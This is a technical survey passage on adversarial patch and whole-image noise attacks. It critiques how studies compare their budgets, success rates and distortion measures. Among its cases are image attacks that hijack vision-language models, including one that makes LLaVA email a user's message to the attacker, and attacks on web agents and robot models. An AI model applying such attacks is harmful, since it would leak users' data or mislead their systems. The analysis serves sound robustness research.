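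Results from real websites point the same way but are more confounded. Against SeeAct, one of the agents tested, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on retail sites and 74% on a home-services site, averaged over the five models. Han and colleagues note that the home-services listings often had smaller thumbnails, but also that users there asked for things such as a babysitter with experience, a choice that a picture may influence less.

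In a separate test on retail pages, Han and colleagues varied the amplitude limit. The mean success rate was 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. Success fell faster as the limit got lower, just as it did when the picture shrank, as expected from the rule from Godfrey and colleagues. Because the two tests used different pages, we can't tell whether halving the limit reduces success as much as halving the area. The study also has no whole-page result for comparison, because it covered only attackers who control part of a page.

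### Thresholds for patches

The success of a patch attack can rise steeply with patch size. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests patches on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. With full access to the model, the attack had only modest success when the patch covered up to 1% of the image. It succeeded 77% of the time at 2%, 99% at 5%, and 100% at larger sizes. Results varied most across three random seeds when the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image.

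On this model, patch area has a very large effect on success between 1% and 2% but hardly any between 5% and 10%, so a study's conclusion about area depends on which sizes it compares. Results also differ between seeds, so a single run near the threshold is weak evidence.

A patch of the same size can be much less effective when the attacker lacks access to the target. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) transferred an attack from one robot model to another, and the robot still completed 79.75% of its tasks with a 3% patch and 61.50% with a 5% patch. The two papers use different target models and measures of success, so the gap can't all be due to access. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested patches of 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%, and failure rates rose with patch size for every robot model tested.

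*Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports an exception in which a larger patch succeeded less often. The attacker tried to make an undefended model that reads images and text write a particular string. A patch in a fixed place succeeded every time, even at 80 pixels. When the patch moved around the image, it succeeded 48.18% of the time at 320 pixels and only 9.09% at 400 pixels.

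A 400-pixel patch can in principle do worse than a 320-pixel one, even though it is larger. A moving patch places one fixed pattern over different parts of a picture, so the larger patch can't act as the smaller one by leaving its outer rim alone. The rim has to overwrite whatever lies under it. Still, the larger patch gives the attacker 57,600 more pixels to work with, and a stalled search seems at least as plausible a cause of the worse result as the extra covered area. A new run with more computing time would help separate the two.

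### Position at a fixed size

One region can be much more useful to an attacker than another of the same area. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built the PatchMap benchmark to measure this. They pasted ready-made patches of 50 by 50 pixels, and smaller copies of 25 and 10 pixels, at every second pixel across ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The pattern stayed the same at every location, so only the position varied. The table gives their results for one pattern, an image of a plate, against a ResNet-50. In the last column, a photograph counts as fooled if at least one position produced a wrong label.

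| Patch side | Share of the picture | ASR at a random position | ASR at the best position for each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5% | 39% | 84% |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 19% | 79% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | not reported | 69% |

Quadrupling the area of a randomly placed patch raised success from 19% to 39%. Moving the smaller patch to its best position raised it to 79%. Even the 10-pixel patch, with one twenty-fifth of the area, did far better at its best position than the 50-pixel patch did at a random one. (Kimhi and colleagues describe the 10-pixel patch as about 2% of the picture, but the dimensions give 0.2%.)

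To match the figures in the last column, an attacker would have to try thousands of positions on each photograph. Some photographs may also be so close to the boundary between two labels that covering one small detail with anything would change the predicted label. Testing a plain grey square would show how often that happens. The benchmark also covers less than the paper's word "exhaustive" suggests. Its 110 million placements are about 0.6% of the 18.8 billion that the full design allows, and discarding patches that overlap the edge cannot explain most of the difference. The benchmark therefore seems to cover positions densely but only a small part of the possible combinations of photograph, pattern and size.

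An attacker without any access to the classifier gains less from choosing the position. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate network that outlines objects, and placed the 50-pixel patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. The success rate on the ResNet-50 was 46%, compared with 39% for random placement and 32% for the best of four preset offsets from the centre. Success rates for the same pattern, at the same size and on the same kind of classifier, therefore range from 32% to 84% depending on how the attacker chooses the position, so a report that gives only the area, 5%, omits most of what determined the result.

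Position also matters for faint noise. Shirian and Vadaei varied how strongly their attack favours sensitive pixels while keeping the total change fixed. With no preference, the most important 10% of locations received 10.5% of the change, and the attack succeeded 24.0% of the time on ImageNet. With a moderate preference, those locations received 21.2% of the change and success rose to 40.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same adjustment raised success from 10.2% to 20.6%. The attack could always change any part of the image, but concentrating the same total in fewer places increased the largest change to any single value.

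## Can a strong patch be compared with faint noise over the whole image?

A patch attacker can change less of the image than a whole-image noise attacker, but can change each pixel more. Neither can make all of the other's changes, so we can't tell from the budgets alone which attack should succeed more often. Researchers can still run both on the same model with the same goal and find budgets that lead to similar success. Those budgets show roughly how much extra amplitude makes up for a smaller area, but the amount varies with the goal, the model and how much the attacker knows about where the patch will be.

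### Two early patch attacks

Brown and colleagues deliberately used visible patches. They argued that an attacker may prefer a large, effective change to a faint one because many systems run without a person checking each input. They computed each patch by trying it in random placements on many photographs and adjusting it to make the target label more likely on average. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers much less often than the computed patches.

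Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used a smaller patch, 42 by 42 pixels or about 2% of the image, and kept it off the main object. They first fitted each patch to one image and one position, and the target label scored highest in 91% of cases. Moving the patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence.

They then computed 14 patterns that had to work on any photograph and at any position. In one version, the pattern's pixels could take any value, including values that no image file can store. In the other, they had to stay within the valid range. The table shows how often the patterns worked on 100 new photographs.

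| Definition of success | Any value | Valid pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label ranked first | 89% | 74.1% |
| Any label other than the original | 100% | 78.9% |

"No amplitude limit" can therefore mean two different budgets for a patch, with success rates about 15 to 21 percentage points apart. The definition of success matters even more. The choice of target label also had a large effect. Within the valid range, the baseball pattern worked on 98% of banana photographs and the volcano pattern on 6%.

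### Both budgets on one model

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested patches and whole-image noise on LLaVA, a model that answers written questions about a picture. They studied four kinds of attack and tried both patches and noise for two of them. One of these two was meant to make the model write a particular sentence exactly, and the other to make it copy the user's message into a command that would email the message to the attacker. Each altered picture had to work with instructions that were not used to create it. The table gives the success rates, with areas calculated for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

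| Budget | Share of picture | Exact sentence | Leaked message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise up to 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Noise up to 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide | 13% | 100% | 79% |
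| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels wide | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide | 80% | 99% | 36% |

When the goal is the exact sentence, a fixed 60-pixel patch works about as well as noise at 4/255. When the goal is the leaked message, the same patch succeeds 4% of the time and the same noise 80% of the time. Matching the noise on this second goal takes an 80-pixel patch, which has almost twice the area. A researcher who matched the budgets on the first goal and then tested only the second would conclude that noise is 20 times as effective as a patch.

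The search also affected the results. Success at leaking the message fell from 80% to 73% when the noise limit rose from 4/255 to 8/255, so the search at 8/255 must have missed a better image. The search may also explain some of the differences between patches and noise, especially as Bailey and colleagues used different step sizes for the two.

Processing the image after the attack can also change the ranking. In a preliminary test, the moving patches still worked after heavy JPEG compression and after random noise was added, while attacks with low noise limits were more fragile. Two attacks that do equally well on an original file may therefore do very differently on a website that compresses uploads.

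### Uncertain position as part of the budget

The fixed and moving patches had the same freedom inside their regions. The difference was that the attacker knew where the fixed patch would be. Let s(δ, m) be 1 if pattern δ succeeds at position m, and 0 if it fails. For a given picture and patch size,

max over δ of [average over m of s(δ, m)] ≤ average over m of [max over δ of s(δ, m)] ≤ max over δ and m of s(δ, m).

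The first quantity applies to an attacker who must finish the pattern before learning its position. The second is the average result for an attacker who learns the position first and can make a different pattern for each one. The third applies to an attacker who chooses both the pattern and the position. All three attackers use patterns of the same area and amplitude, but their best possible success rates can differ greatly.

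For the exact sentence, the fixed patch started to work between 40 and 60 pixels wide, and the moving patch between 120 and 160. Not knowing the position therefore multiplied the area needed by between 4 and 16. If the moving patch must stay inside the picture, it has 105 possible positions in each direction when it is 120 pixels wide and 65 when it is 160. The 160-pixel patch covers the central 96 by 96 pixels wherever it lands, so a larger patch gives the attacker both more pixels and a better idea of where they will be.

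Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work wherever it was placed, so working in any position was part of their goal. An advertiser whose slot moves each time a page loads faces the same requirement because they can't control where the mask falls, and that limit is part of their budget. Testing the attack in a fixed slot would overestimate the advertiser's chances.

### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

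Even when neither attack has an amplitude limit, the number of changed pixels is not a fair common measure, as results from Croce and colleagues show. They set separate budgets for scattered pixels, square patches and frames around the edge, and all three attacks could change pixels to any valid value. The table compares scattered pixels with a patch on two ImageNet classifiers, using untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries.

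| Budget | Pixels changed | ASR on VGG | ASR on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Scattered pixels | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Patch of 20 by 20 | 400 | 87.8% | 79.5% |

Fifty scattered pixels succeeded more often than a patch with eight times as many, even though the attacker could choose the patch's position. Part of the gap came from the search method, because a white-box attack with the same patch size succeeded 98.3% of the time on VGG, slightly more often than the 50 scattered pixels. On ResNet it succeeded only 82.2% of the time, much less often than the scattered pixels.

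A frame two pixels wide has 1,776 pixels, more than four times as many as the patch, but they are all at the edge, where they may matter less to the classifier. Croce and colleagues also adapted the search to each budget. For untargeted patches, the search moves the square once after every four colour changes, while for frames it changes only the colours. They compared algorithms within each budget and did not combine the three budgets into one ranking.

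### Patches in front of a camera

The patches in these digital tests went straight into image files. An attacker who sticks a patch on a real object has less control, because the camera angle and lighting vary. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on traffic signs. They collected 14,651 signs from street photographs and worked out how a flat sticker on each one would be tilted and lit. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the sign missed it or gave it the wrong class once the patch was added.

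For comparison, they built a simpler benchmark of the kind common in earlier work, pasting a clean image of a sign onto a background and rotating the sign by up to 15 degrees. The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large one was two 10-by-20-inch rectangles. The table shows success rates on three detectors without special defences, with the realistic signs grouped into 11 classes by shape and size.

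| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The realistic test cut the small patch's success rate by 29 to 50 percentage points. Lighting mattered more than angle. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. They conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than people had believed. That conclusion is fair for the small patch, but the large patch still succeeded on more than four fifths of the signs.

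They also contrast their small patches with faint whole-image noise, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time in another study. This comparison can't establish which budget is stronger, because the experiments differed and they adjusted their patches for angle and lighting. A fair test would put both attacks through the same camera conditions, but an attacker has no practical way to print faint noise over a whole street scene.

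*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) reports an average success rate of 70% for printed patches across five kinds of object, which is higher than the rate for the small patches in the realistic benchmark. The test used five photographs of each, so the margin of error is roughly 18 points either way. Any wrong label counted as a success. Hingun and colleagues had built their benchmark because physical tests of this size are too small for statistical conclusions, so the newer result shows that printed patches can work but not how often they do.

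### A baseline limited to 16/255

The main experiments in the IAP paper were digital and contain a mismatch in amplitude. IAP is a method for making patches that people find hard to see. It looks for a place where the classifier is sensitive and the texture hides changes, then brightens or darkens the pixels there while trying to preserve their basic colour. The patch covers 14% of the picture.

One baseline, masked PGD, runs PGD inside a patch region. Dutta and Zhang limited its amplitude to 16/255 but set no such limit for IAP. IAP's algorithm only keeps pixel values within the valid range, and Dutta and Zhang confirm in the supplement that the update rule does not limit the size of the changes. They argue in the main paper that unlimited changes are essential for targeted patch attacks. The table compares the success rates on ImageNet with those of LaVAN, which also had no amplitude limit.

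| Classifier | Masked PGD, up to 16/255 | LaVAN, no limit | IAP, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Swin Transformer Base | 70.5% | 100% | 99.4% |

The largest gap is on Swin Transformer Base, where IAP beat masked PGD by 28.9 points. LaVAN did even better than IAP there, so the extra amplitude may explain the whole gap. Testing whether IAP's search is better would require running it at 16/255 in the same region as masked PGD, or raising the limit on masked PGD.

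This is a problem only for using the difference in success rates as evidence for IAP's algorithm. It does not refute the paper's main claim that IAP combines high success with low visibility. IAP's patches also scored better than masked PGD's on measures of visual similarity, despite having no amplitude limit.

In the same experiments, IAP succeeded 72.2% of the time on Swin Transformer Base with a patch covering 2% of the image, about as often as masked PGD did with a region covering 14%. Without an amplitude limit, an attacker could achieve similar success with roughly one seventh of the area, though the difference in algorithms may account for part of this reduction.

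### A baseline with and without its limit

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, deal with this problem more openly. VIP is meant to protect privacy by altering a picture so that a vision-language model cannot recognise a chosen object but can still describe the rest. The changes reduce the weight that the model's image encoder gives to the parts of the picture containing the object.

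The baseline was PRM, an attack that disrupts the features the encoder extracts. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues adapted it to target the same object and ran it with and without its usual amplitude limit. VIP had no limit in the main experiments, but they also tested it with a limit of 20/255 on two of the models. The table shows how often the model still detected the object, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

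| Model | PRM with limit | PRM without limit | VIP without limit | VIP up to 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 17.1% | 13.5% | 1.7% | not reported |
| Instruct-BLIP | 34.1% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 39.6% |
| BLIP2-T5 | 19.6% | 14.3% | 6.1% | 30.8% |

On Instruct-BLIP, VIP leads the baseline by 23.6 points when only the baseline has a limit, but by 7 points when neither attack does. When both have a limit, VIP hides fewer objects than PRM on both models tested.

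The paper does not give PRM's limit as a number, so the two limited attacks may not have had the same limit. PRM's pictures stayed closer to the originals, which suggests that its limit was below 20/255. If so, PRM hid more objects under a lower limit.

VIP also aims to preserve the rest of the description when it hides an object. Among pictures in which Instruct-BLIP no longer detected the object, captions after VIP at 20/255 had an average similarity of 0.293 to the original captions, compared with 0.147 after limited PRM. Limited VIP hid fewer objects but preserved more of the original description when it succeeded, a trade-off that a ranking by detection alone would not show.

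"Region" can also refer to what an attack targets rather than what it may change. In VIP, the region marks the object to hide and covers more than 60% of the image on average. The published algorithm doesn't mask the noise, so the attack can change any part of the image. VIP is therefore a whole-image attack with a local goal, and its results don't show what an attacker could do by changing only that region.

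### Calibration by effect

Converting one norm into another cannot make a patch and faint noise equally effective on every model. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, instead set each attack's budget by how much the attack harms models adversarially trained against it, meaning models trained on attacked images with their correct labels.

For each attack, researchers trained a series of ResNet-50 classifiers against different amounts of distortion. They then attacked these reference models at a given budget and recorded the highest accuracy that any of them kept. Budgets for two attacks count as roughly equal if this accuracy is about the same. Ordinary classifiers would be less useful for this comparison, because even modest budgets can reduce their accuracy to almost zero.

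Kang and colleagues tested a range of distortion sizes, each twice the last. For each attack, they chose the six sizes whose accuracies were closest overall to those for L∞ noise at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps of 1/255. The table shows three of the six sizes for L∞ noise and two other attacks, Gabor, which adds a computed striped texture, and Fog, which adds a computed mist. Each cell gives the distortion size in the attack's own units, followed by the accuracy of the best reference model on 100 ImageNet classes.

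| Level | L∞ noise | Gabor | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4: 76.2% | 25: 79.8% | 512: 79.0% |
| 4 | 8: 66.9% | 400: 66.2% | 2,048: 68.4% |
| 6 | 32: 12.9% | 1,600: 14.6% | 8,192: 64.7% |

At level 4, the three attacks are similar in strength even though they are measured in unrelated units. At level 6, Fog is much weaker than the other two because no size in the range tested did enough harm to the model trained against it. Attacks at the same level can therefore differ greatly in strength, so a study should report the accuracies as well.

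The paper includes no patch attacks, but the same method would work for them. Researchers could train models against patches of increasing size and find the size at which the best model keeps about 67% accuracy. A patch of that size would count as equal to whole-image noise at 8/255. They would also have to set rules for placing the patch, since a moving patch and a fixed one of the same size would need separate calibrations.

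The result depends heavily on the reference models and the pictures used to train them. Elastic, another attack in the study, shifts parts of the picture by small distances. On the ImageNet classes, Elastic at size 2 left 78.1% accuracy, close to the 76.2% for noise at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, with a different reference network, Elastic at the same size left 45.4%, close to the 46.5% for noise at 16/255. One likely reason for the difference is that a two-pixel shift is much larger relative to a CIFAR-10 picture, which is only 32 pixels wide.

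Patches can be just as sensitive to the choice of model. Hingun and colleagues also tested detectors they had trained against patches. The large patch succeeded 64.3% of the time on the trained version of YOLOF, but only 4.3% on the trained DINO. The same patch would therefore look severe if calibrated on YOLOF and almost harmless if calibrated on DINO. Hingun and colleagues were surprised by how well the trained detectors resisted the patches, and called for more research before anyone relies on the result. If a stronger attack later defeats the trained DINO, any budget calibrated on that model will have to change.

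Calibration also cannot show which of two attacks is stronger, because it sets their budgets to do equal harm to the reference models. It is more useful for checking whether another model has an unusual weakness. Kang and colleagues score a model by adding up its accuracy at the six budgets, dividing by the reference total and multiplying by 100. A model trained against L∞ noise of up to 32/255 scored 88.1 against L∞ noise but 41.9 against L2 noise. If patches were scored on the same scale, a similar gap would show that a defence against faint noise protects much less against a patch.

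## Does a restricted attack really need less perturbation?

The smallest change that fools a model is never smaller for an attack confined to one region than for a whole-image attack, whichever norm measures it, because the whole-image attack can make any change the regional one can. Several papers report that regional attacks work about as well as whole-image attacks while distorting the picture less. If an experiment finds that the regional attack needs less distortion, either its whole-image algorithm used more than it needed or the two averages it compares cover different images. A regional change may still be harder to see, but that claim needs different evidence.

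### Nine masks on three classifiers

In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) claim that a restricted attack needs less perturbation. They multiplied each step of an ordinary iterative attack by a mask, then tested how often the altered images transferred between three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which gave six pairs of source and target. The attack ran for 250 steps, each changing every permitted value by about 1/255, with no limit on the total change except the valid pixel range.

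The nine masks were central squares, frames around the edge and randomly scattered pixels, each covering about 17%, 28% or 45% of the image. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers collected 2,000 images on which the whole-image attack had transferred, then attacked the same images again with each mask. On average, the masked attacks still transferred on 76% of them.

The table shows the mean distortion of the images that transferred, for two of the six pairs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The paper's frame widths add two opposite sides together, so its "20px" frame is 10 pixels wide on each side.

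| Allowed region | ResNet-50 to AlexNet: L2 | L∞ | AlexNet to ResNet-50: L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.79 | 0.07 | 6.39 | 0.05 |
| Central square, 90 pixels wide | 3.54 | 0.09 | 5.33 | 0.11 |
| Central square, 150 pixels wide | 6.64 | 0.11 | 6.46 | 0.09 |
| Frame, 10 pixels on each side | 4.77 | 0.13 | 10.1 | 0.20 |
| Frame, 29 pixels on each side | 7.02 | 0.12 | 7.23 | 0.09 |
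| Random 17% of pixels | 4.59 | 0.10 | 7.41 | 0.13 |

Over all six pairs, the central squares lowered mean L2 in 14 of 18 cases, the random masks in 5 of 18 and the frames in 4 of 18. Overall, masking raised mean L2 more often than it lowered it. Mean L∞ rose for every square and every frame. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that 43% of the individual masked images had a lower L∞ than their whole-image counterparts, but most did not.

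Even where L2 fell the most, the noise was stronger inside the square. The 90-pixel square contains 24,300 of the picture's 150,528 values. If those values had changed by as much as under the whole-image attack, L2 would have dropped by 60%. It dropped by 48%, so a typical value inside the square changed about 30% more than under the whole-image attack. L∞ rose by a similar proportion, from 0.07 to 0.09.

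### Wasted distortion

The attack moves every permitted value by the same step, whether or not the classifier pays much attention to it. This is efficient when the budget limits L∞ and wasteful when it limits L2. In the linear model, suppose a region covers a share a of the picture and holds a share p of the total absolute weight. To match the effect of the whole-image attack, the amplitude inside the region must be 1/p times as high, which makes the L2 length

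√a ÷ p

times as long. The 90-pixel square therefore lowers L2 if it holds more than 40% of the weight, and raises L∞ unless it holds all of it. A thin frame would also need about 40% of the weight, which is unlikely at the edge of a photograph. The calculation fits the main pattern in the results.

An attack that minimises L2 already changes unimportant values very little, so a mask has less unnecessary perturbation to remove. *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds faint noise to the areas that most influence the classifier's answer. On ImageNet, its mean L2 was 1.33, compared with 14.92 for whole-image PGD. But PGD does not minimise the perturbation within its fixed limit, which was 16/255. The whole-image C&W attack, which does minimise L2, had a lower mean of 1.13 and succeeded almost as often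 as the restricted attack (99.33% compared with 99.80%).

On CIFAR-10, the regional attack had a lower L2 distortion (0.40) than C&W (0.49). C&W could also have made any change available to the regional attack, so this gap comes from differences in how the two attacks search. To compare required distortion, a researcher should run the same minimising algorithm with and without the mask, and count any smaller regional perturbation as a whole-image solution too.

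### Choosing images by one attack's success

The figure of 76% depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. Suppose a whole-image attack and a regional attack each transfer on 40 of 100 photographs, with 30 in common, so both score 40%. Each can succeed where the other fails because neither attacker can see the target model while computing the change. If a study keeps only the 40 photographs on which the whole-image attack worked, that attack scores 100% and the regional attack 75%. If it keeps only the 40 on which the regional attack worked, the scores swap.

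A retention rate of 76% could therefore mean that the two attacks are equally good or that the regional attack is much worse. The selection puts the regional attack at a disadvantage because it discards every photograph on which only that attack would have transferred. But it also keeps photographs already known to be vulnerable, so the rate for ordinary photographs could be much lower.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Attacks on some photographs transferred between many pairs of classifiers, and these vulnerable photographs also generally needed smaller changes. For about half of the collection, ordinary random noise or a change of contrast changed the label given by at least one classifier.

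The researchers then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs each. The most and least favourable samples differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer success and 1.01 in mean L2. Such extremes are rare, but many of the improvements that papers claim are no larger. Testing both attacks on the same photographs removes most of this luck, as long as both averages are also computed over the same photographs.

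### Averaging over the survivors

Papers usually average distortion over successful attacks only, and two attacks seldom succeed on exactly the same images. In the invented example below, the regional attack needs 20% more distortion than the whole-image attack on every photograph where it succeeds, and it fails on the hardest one.

| Photograph | Whole-image attack | Regional attack |
|---|---|---|
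| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 10 | Fails |
| Mean over successes | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The regional attack appears to need 25% less distortion because its average excludes the photograph on which it failed, which was the one that needed the most distortion. On the four photographs where both attacks succeeded, the mean distortion is 2.5 for the whole-image attack and 3.0 for the regional attack, so the regional attack needs more, as expected.

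In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) report a real case of this kind. They attacked an Inception v3 classifier that had been trained on attacked images. A version of C&W that produces smoother noise had a mean L2 of 6.22, slightly lower than the original's 6.43, but it succeeded on only 75% of images, compared with 95% for the original.

Their remedy is a curve that gives, for each distortion D, the share of all correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds with a distortion of D or less. Failures stay in the denominator, so an attack can't improve its curve by failing on hard images. In the invented example, the whole-image attack succeeds on three of the five photographs with a distortion of 3 or less, and the regional attack succeeds on two. When an attack takes a distortion limit as a setting, Zhang and colleagues run it at several limits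 and keep the smallest successful change for each image.

Survivor bias probably doesn't account for the whole fall in L2 from 6.79 to 3.54 in the 2020 experiment. The whole-image distortions had a standard deviation of 4.31, which limits how low the mean of any large subset can be. If 76% of the photographs survived this mask, their mean under the whole-image attack was at least 4.37, still above 3.54. Survivor bias could explain the entire fall only if fewer than about 64% survived. It could explain all of the smaller fall on the reverse pair, from 6.39 to 5.33. The standard deviation there was 4.50, so at the same 76% survival rate the survivors' whole-image mean could have been as low as 3.86, and the mask may have raised their distortion.

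### Scores that average over the whole picture

Many studies also measure distortion with scores meant to reflect image quality or human perception. Jordan and colleagues proposed such scores for comparing attacks of different kinds, since a slight rotation hardly alters how a picture looks but produces a large L2 or L∞. Three are common:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ √MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value. It is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means less error.
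- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure, normally in many small windows, and averages the results. Identical pictures score 1.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a trained neural network and averages the differences between its internal signals over all positions. Identical pictures score 0.

MSE, PSNR and SSIM all involve an average over the image, so pixels the attacker isn't allowed to change count as perfectly preserved. If the region covers a fraction *a* of the image, the MSE over the whole image is *a* times the MSE inside the region. PSNR is higher over the whole image than inside the region by 10 × log₁₀(1/*a*), or 13 dB for a region covering 5% of the image. The loss in SSIM over the whole image is about *a* times the loss inside the region.

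In this example, one attack changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4 steps of 1/255, and another changes only the values in a 50-pixel square, by 16 steps. The SSIM figures assume that the noise is unrelated to the picture and that pixel values in each window have a standard deviation of 20 steps.

| Score | Whole-image noise, scored anywhere | Square, scored over the image | Square, scored inside it |
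|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| MSE | 16 | 12.8 | 256 |
| PSNR | 36.1 dB | 37.1 dB | 24.0 dB |
| SSIM | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.770 |

The attack restricted to the square scores better than the whole-image attack on every measure computed over the full image, even though it moves each value it changes four times as far. It scores worse on every measure when only the pixels inside the square are counted.

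The effect is large enough to make an obvious patch look subtle. Qian and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.96 for LaVAN, a visible patch attack, compared with 0.95 for whole-image C&W and 0.91 for PGD, even though the patch's L2 was 65 times that of C&W. Judging from the number of changed values, the LaVAN patch covered 5% of the picture and a second visible patch covered 10%. If SSIM had been zero inside both patches, the untouched pixels alone would have given the two images scores of about 0.95 and 0.90. The reported scores were 0.96 and 0.90, so they reflect little more than the share of the picture left uncovered.

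Dutta and Zhang avoid this problem in their main results by scoring only the patch. For a circular patch covering 11% of the picture, they also report scores over the whole image. SSIM was 0.95 inside the patch and 0.99 over the whole image, while LPIPS was 0.085 and 0.016. LPIPS fell about fivefold, rather than the ninefold expected from the patch's area, probably because each position in the network responds to an area of the picture, so the change also affects positions just outside the patch.

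Another weakness of LPIPS is that adversarial noise can fool its network. appliedAI ran PGD against a VGG-16 classifier, then moved the resulting noise patterns onto other photographs, where they looked similar but rarely changed the label. LPIPS with a VGG-16 network gave the successful attacks higher distortion scores than the moved patterns. With AlexNet, the gap almost disappeared for PGD, but not for a different family of attacks. Scoring with a different network from the one attacked therefore helps with only some attacks, and appliedAI's article concludes that researchers still need human surveys.

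### A frame against a fixed step

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023) attack only the edge of the image and report lower error than a baseline called Whole, which attacks every pixel. The table shows results for three of their six convolutional classifiers, with errors averaged over successful attacks and over the full image.

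| Classifier | Attack | ASR | Mean absolute change | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Whole | 99.5% | 3.4 | 19.4 | 36.3 dB |
| VGG16 | Edge | 96% | 0.85 | 8.1 | 39.8 dB |
| ResNet50 | Whole | 100% | 2.9 | 9.9 | 38.3 dB |
| ResNet50 | Edge | 100% | 0.52 | 5.4 | 41.0 dB |
| EfficientNetB1 | Whole | 100% | 3.5 | 20.0 | 35.7 dB |
| EfficientNetB1 | Edge | 99% | 0.99 | 12.4 | 38.1 dB |

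The success rates are so close that survivor bias can hardly matter here, but the two attacks follow different rules. Whole changes every pixel value by 3/255 per step and stops at the first wrong label. Unless some values are already at their minimum or maximum, one step gives a PSNR of 38.6 dB, the best score Whole can get. Even if a change of 1/255 (48.1 dB) would have fooled the classifier, Whole still changes the image by three times as much. The mean absolute change for ResNet50 is close to 3/255, so Whole probably needed only one step for most of those images.

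The edge attack keeps searching for a less distorted solution. It starts with a frame one pixel wide and steps of 10/255, then widens the frame and shrinks the steps. After a success, it stops only if PSNR is above 40 dB or the step size has reached its minimum of 3/255. Otherwise it starts again from the original picture with a wider frame and smaller steps. Alrasheedi and Zhong allowed Whole 50 iterations and the edge attack 15, and say they did this for a fair comparison. But the edge attack gets 15 iterations at each of up to 39 widths, so it can use up to 585 in total.

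Dividing MSE by the mean absolute change gives the average size of the changes, with larger changes counting for more. Across the six classifiers, this average is 9.6 to 13.3 steps for the edge attack and 3.4 to 5.7 for Whole. The edge attack therefore makes fewer but larger changes, and the full-image scores don't show this. A fairer baseline would let Whole start with smaller steps and keep searching for a higher PSNR after its first success.

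### Could a small region still be harder to notice?

It may be fair for full-image scores to count untouched pixels in a regional attack's favour, because an observer may never look at the altered part. Alrasheedi and Zhong chose the edge partly because people tend to look at the centre of a picture. Dutta and Zhang look for textured areas, where changes are harder to see. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on where the region is and what it covers. A small altered region on a plain sky could be more conspicuous than faint noise across the whole image.

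Dutta and Zhang tested visibility on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered, and could pick the altered one or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. Participants identified masked PGD noise, limited to 16/255, 94.5% of the time, and the IAP patch, which has no amplitude limit, 4.2% of the time. A low amplitude limit evidently doesn't guarantee that a change inside a region will be invisible. But both attacks were regional, so the test didn't compare either with whole-image noise. In a separate experiment, larger IAP patches scored better on similarity, which Dutta and Zhang attribute to the change being spread over more pixels. Shrinking a region can therefore make an attack easier to see.

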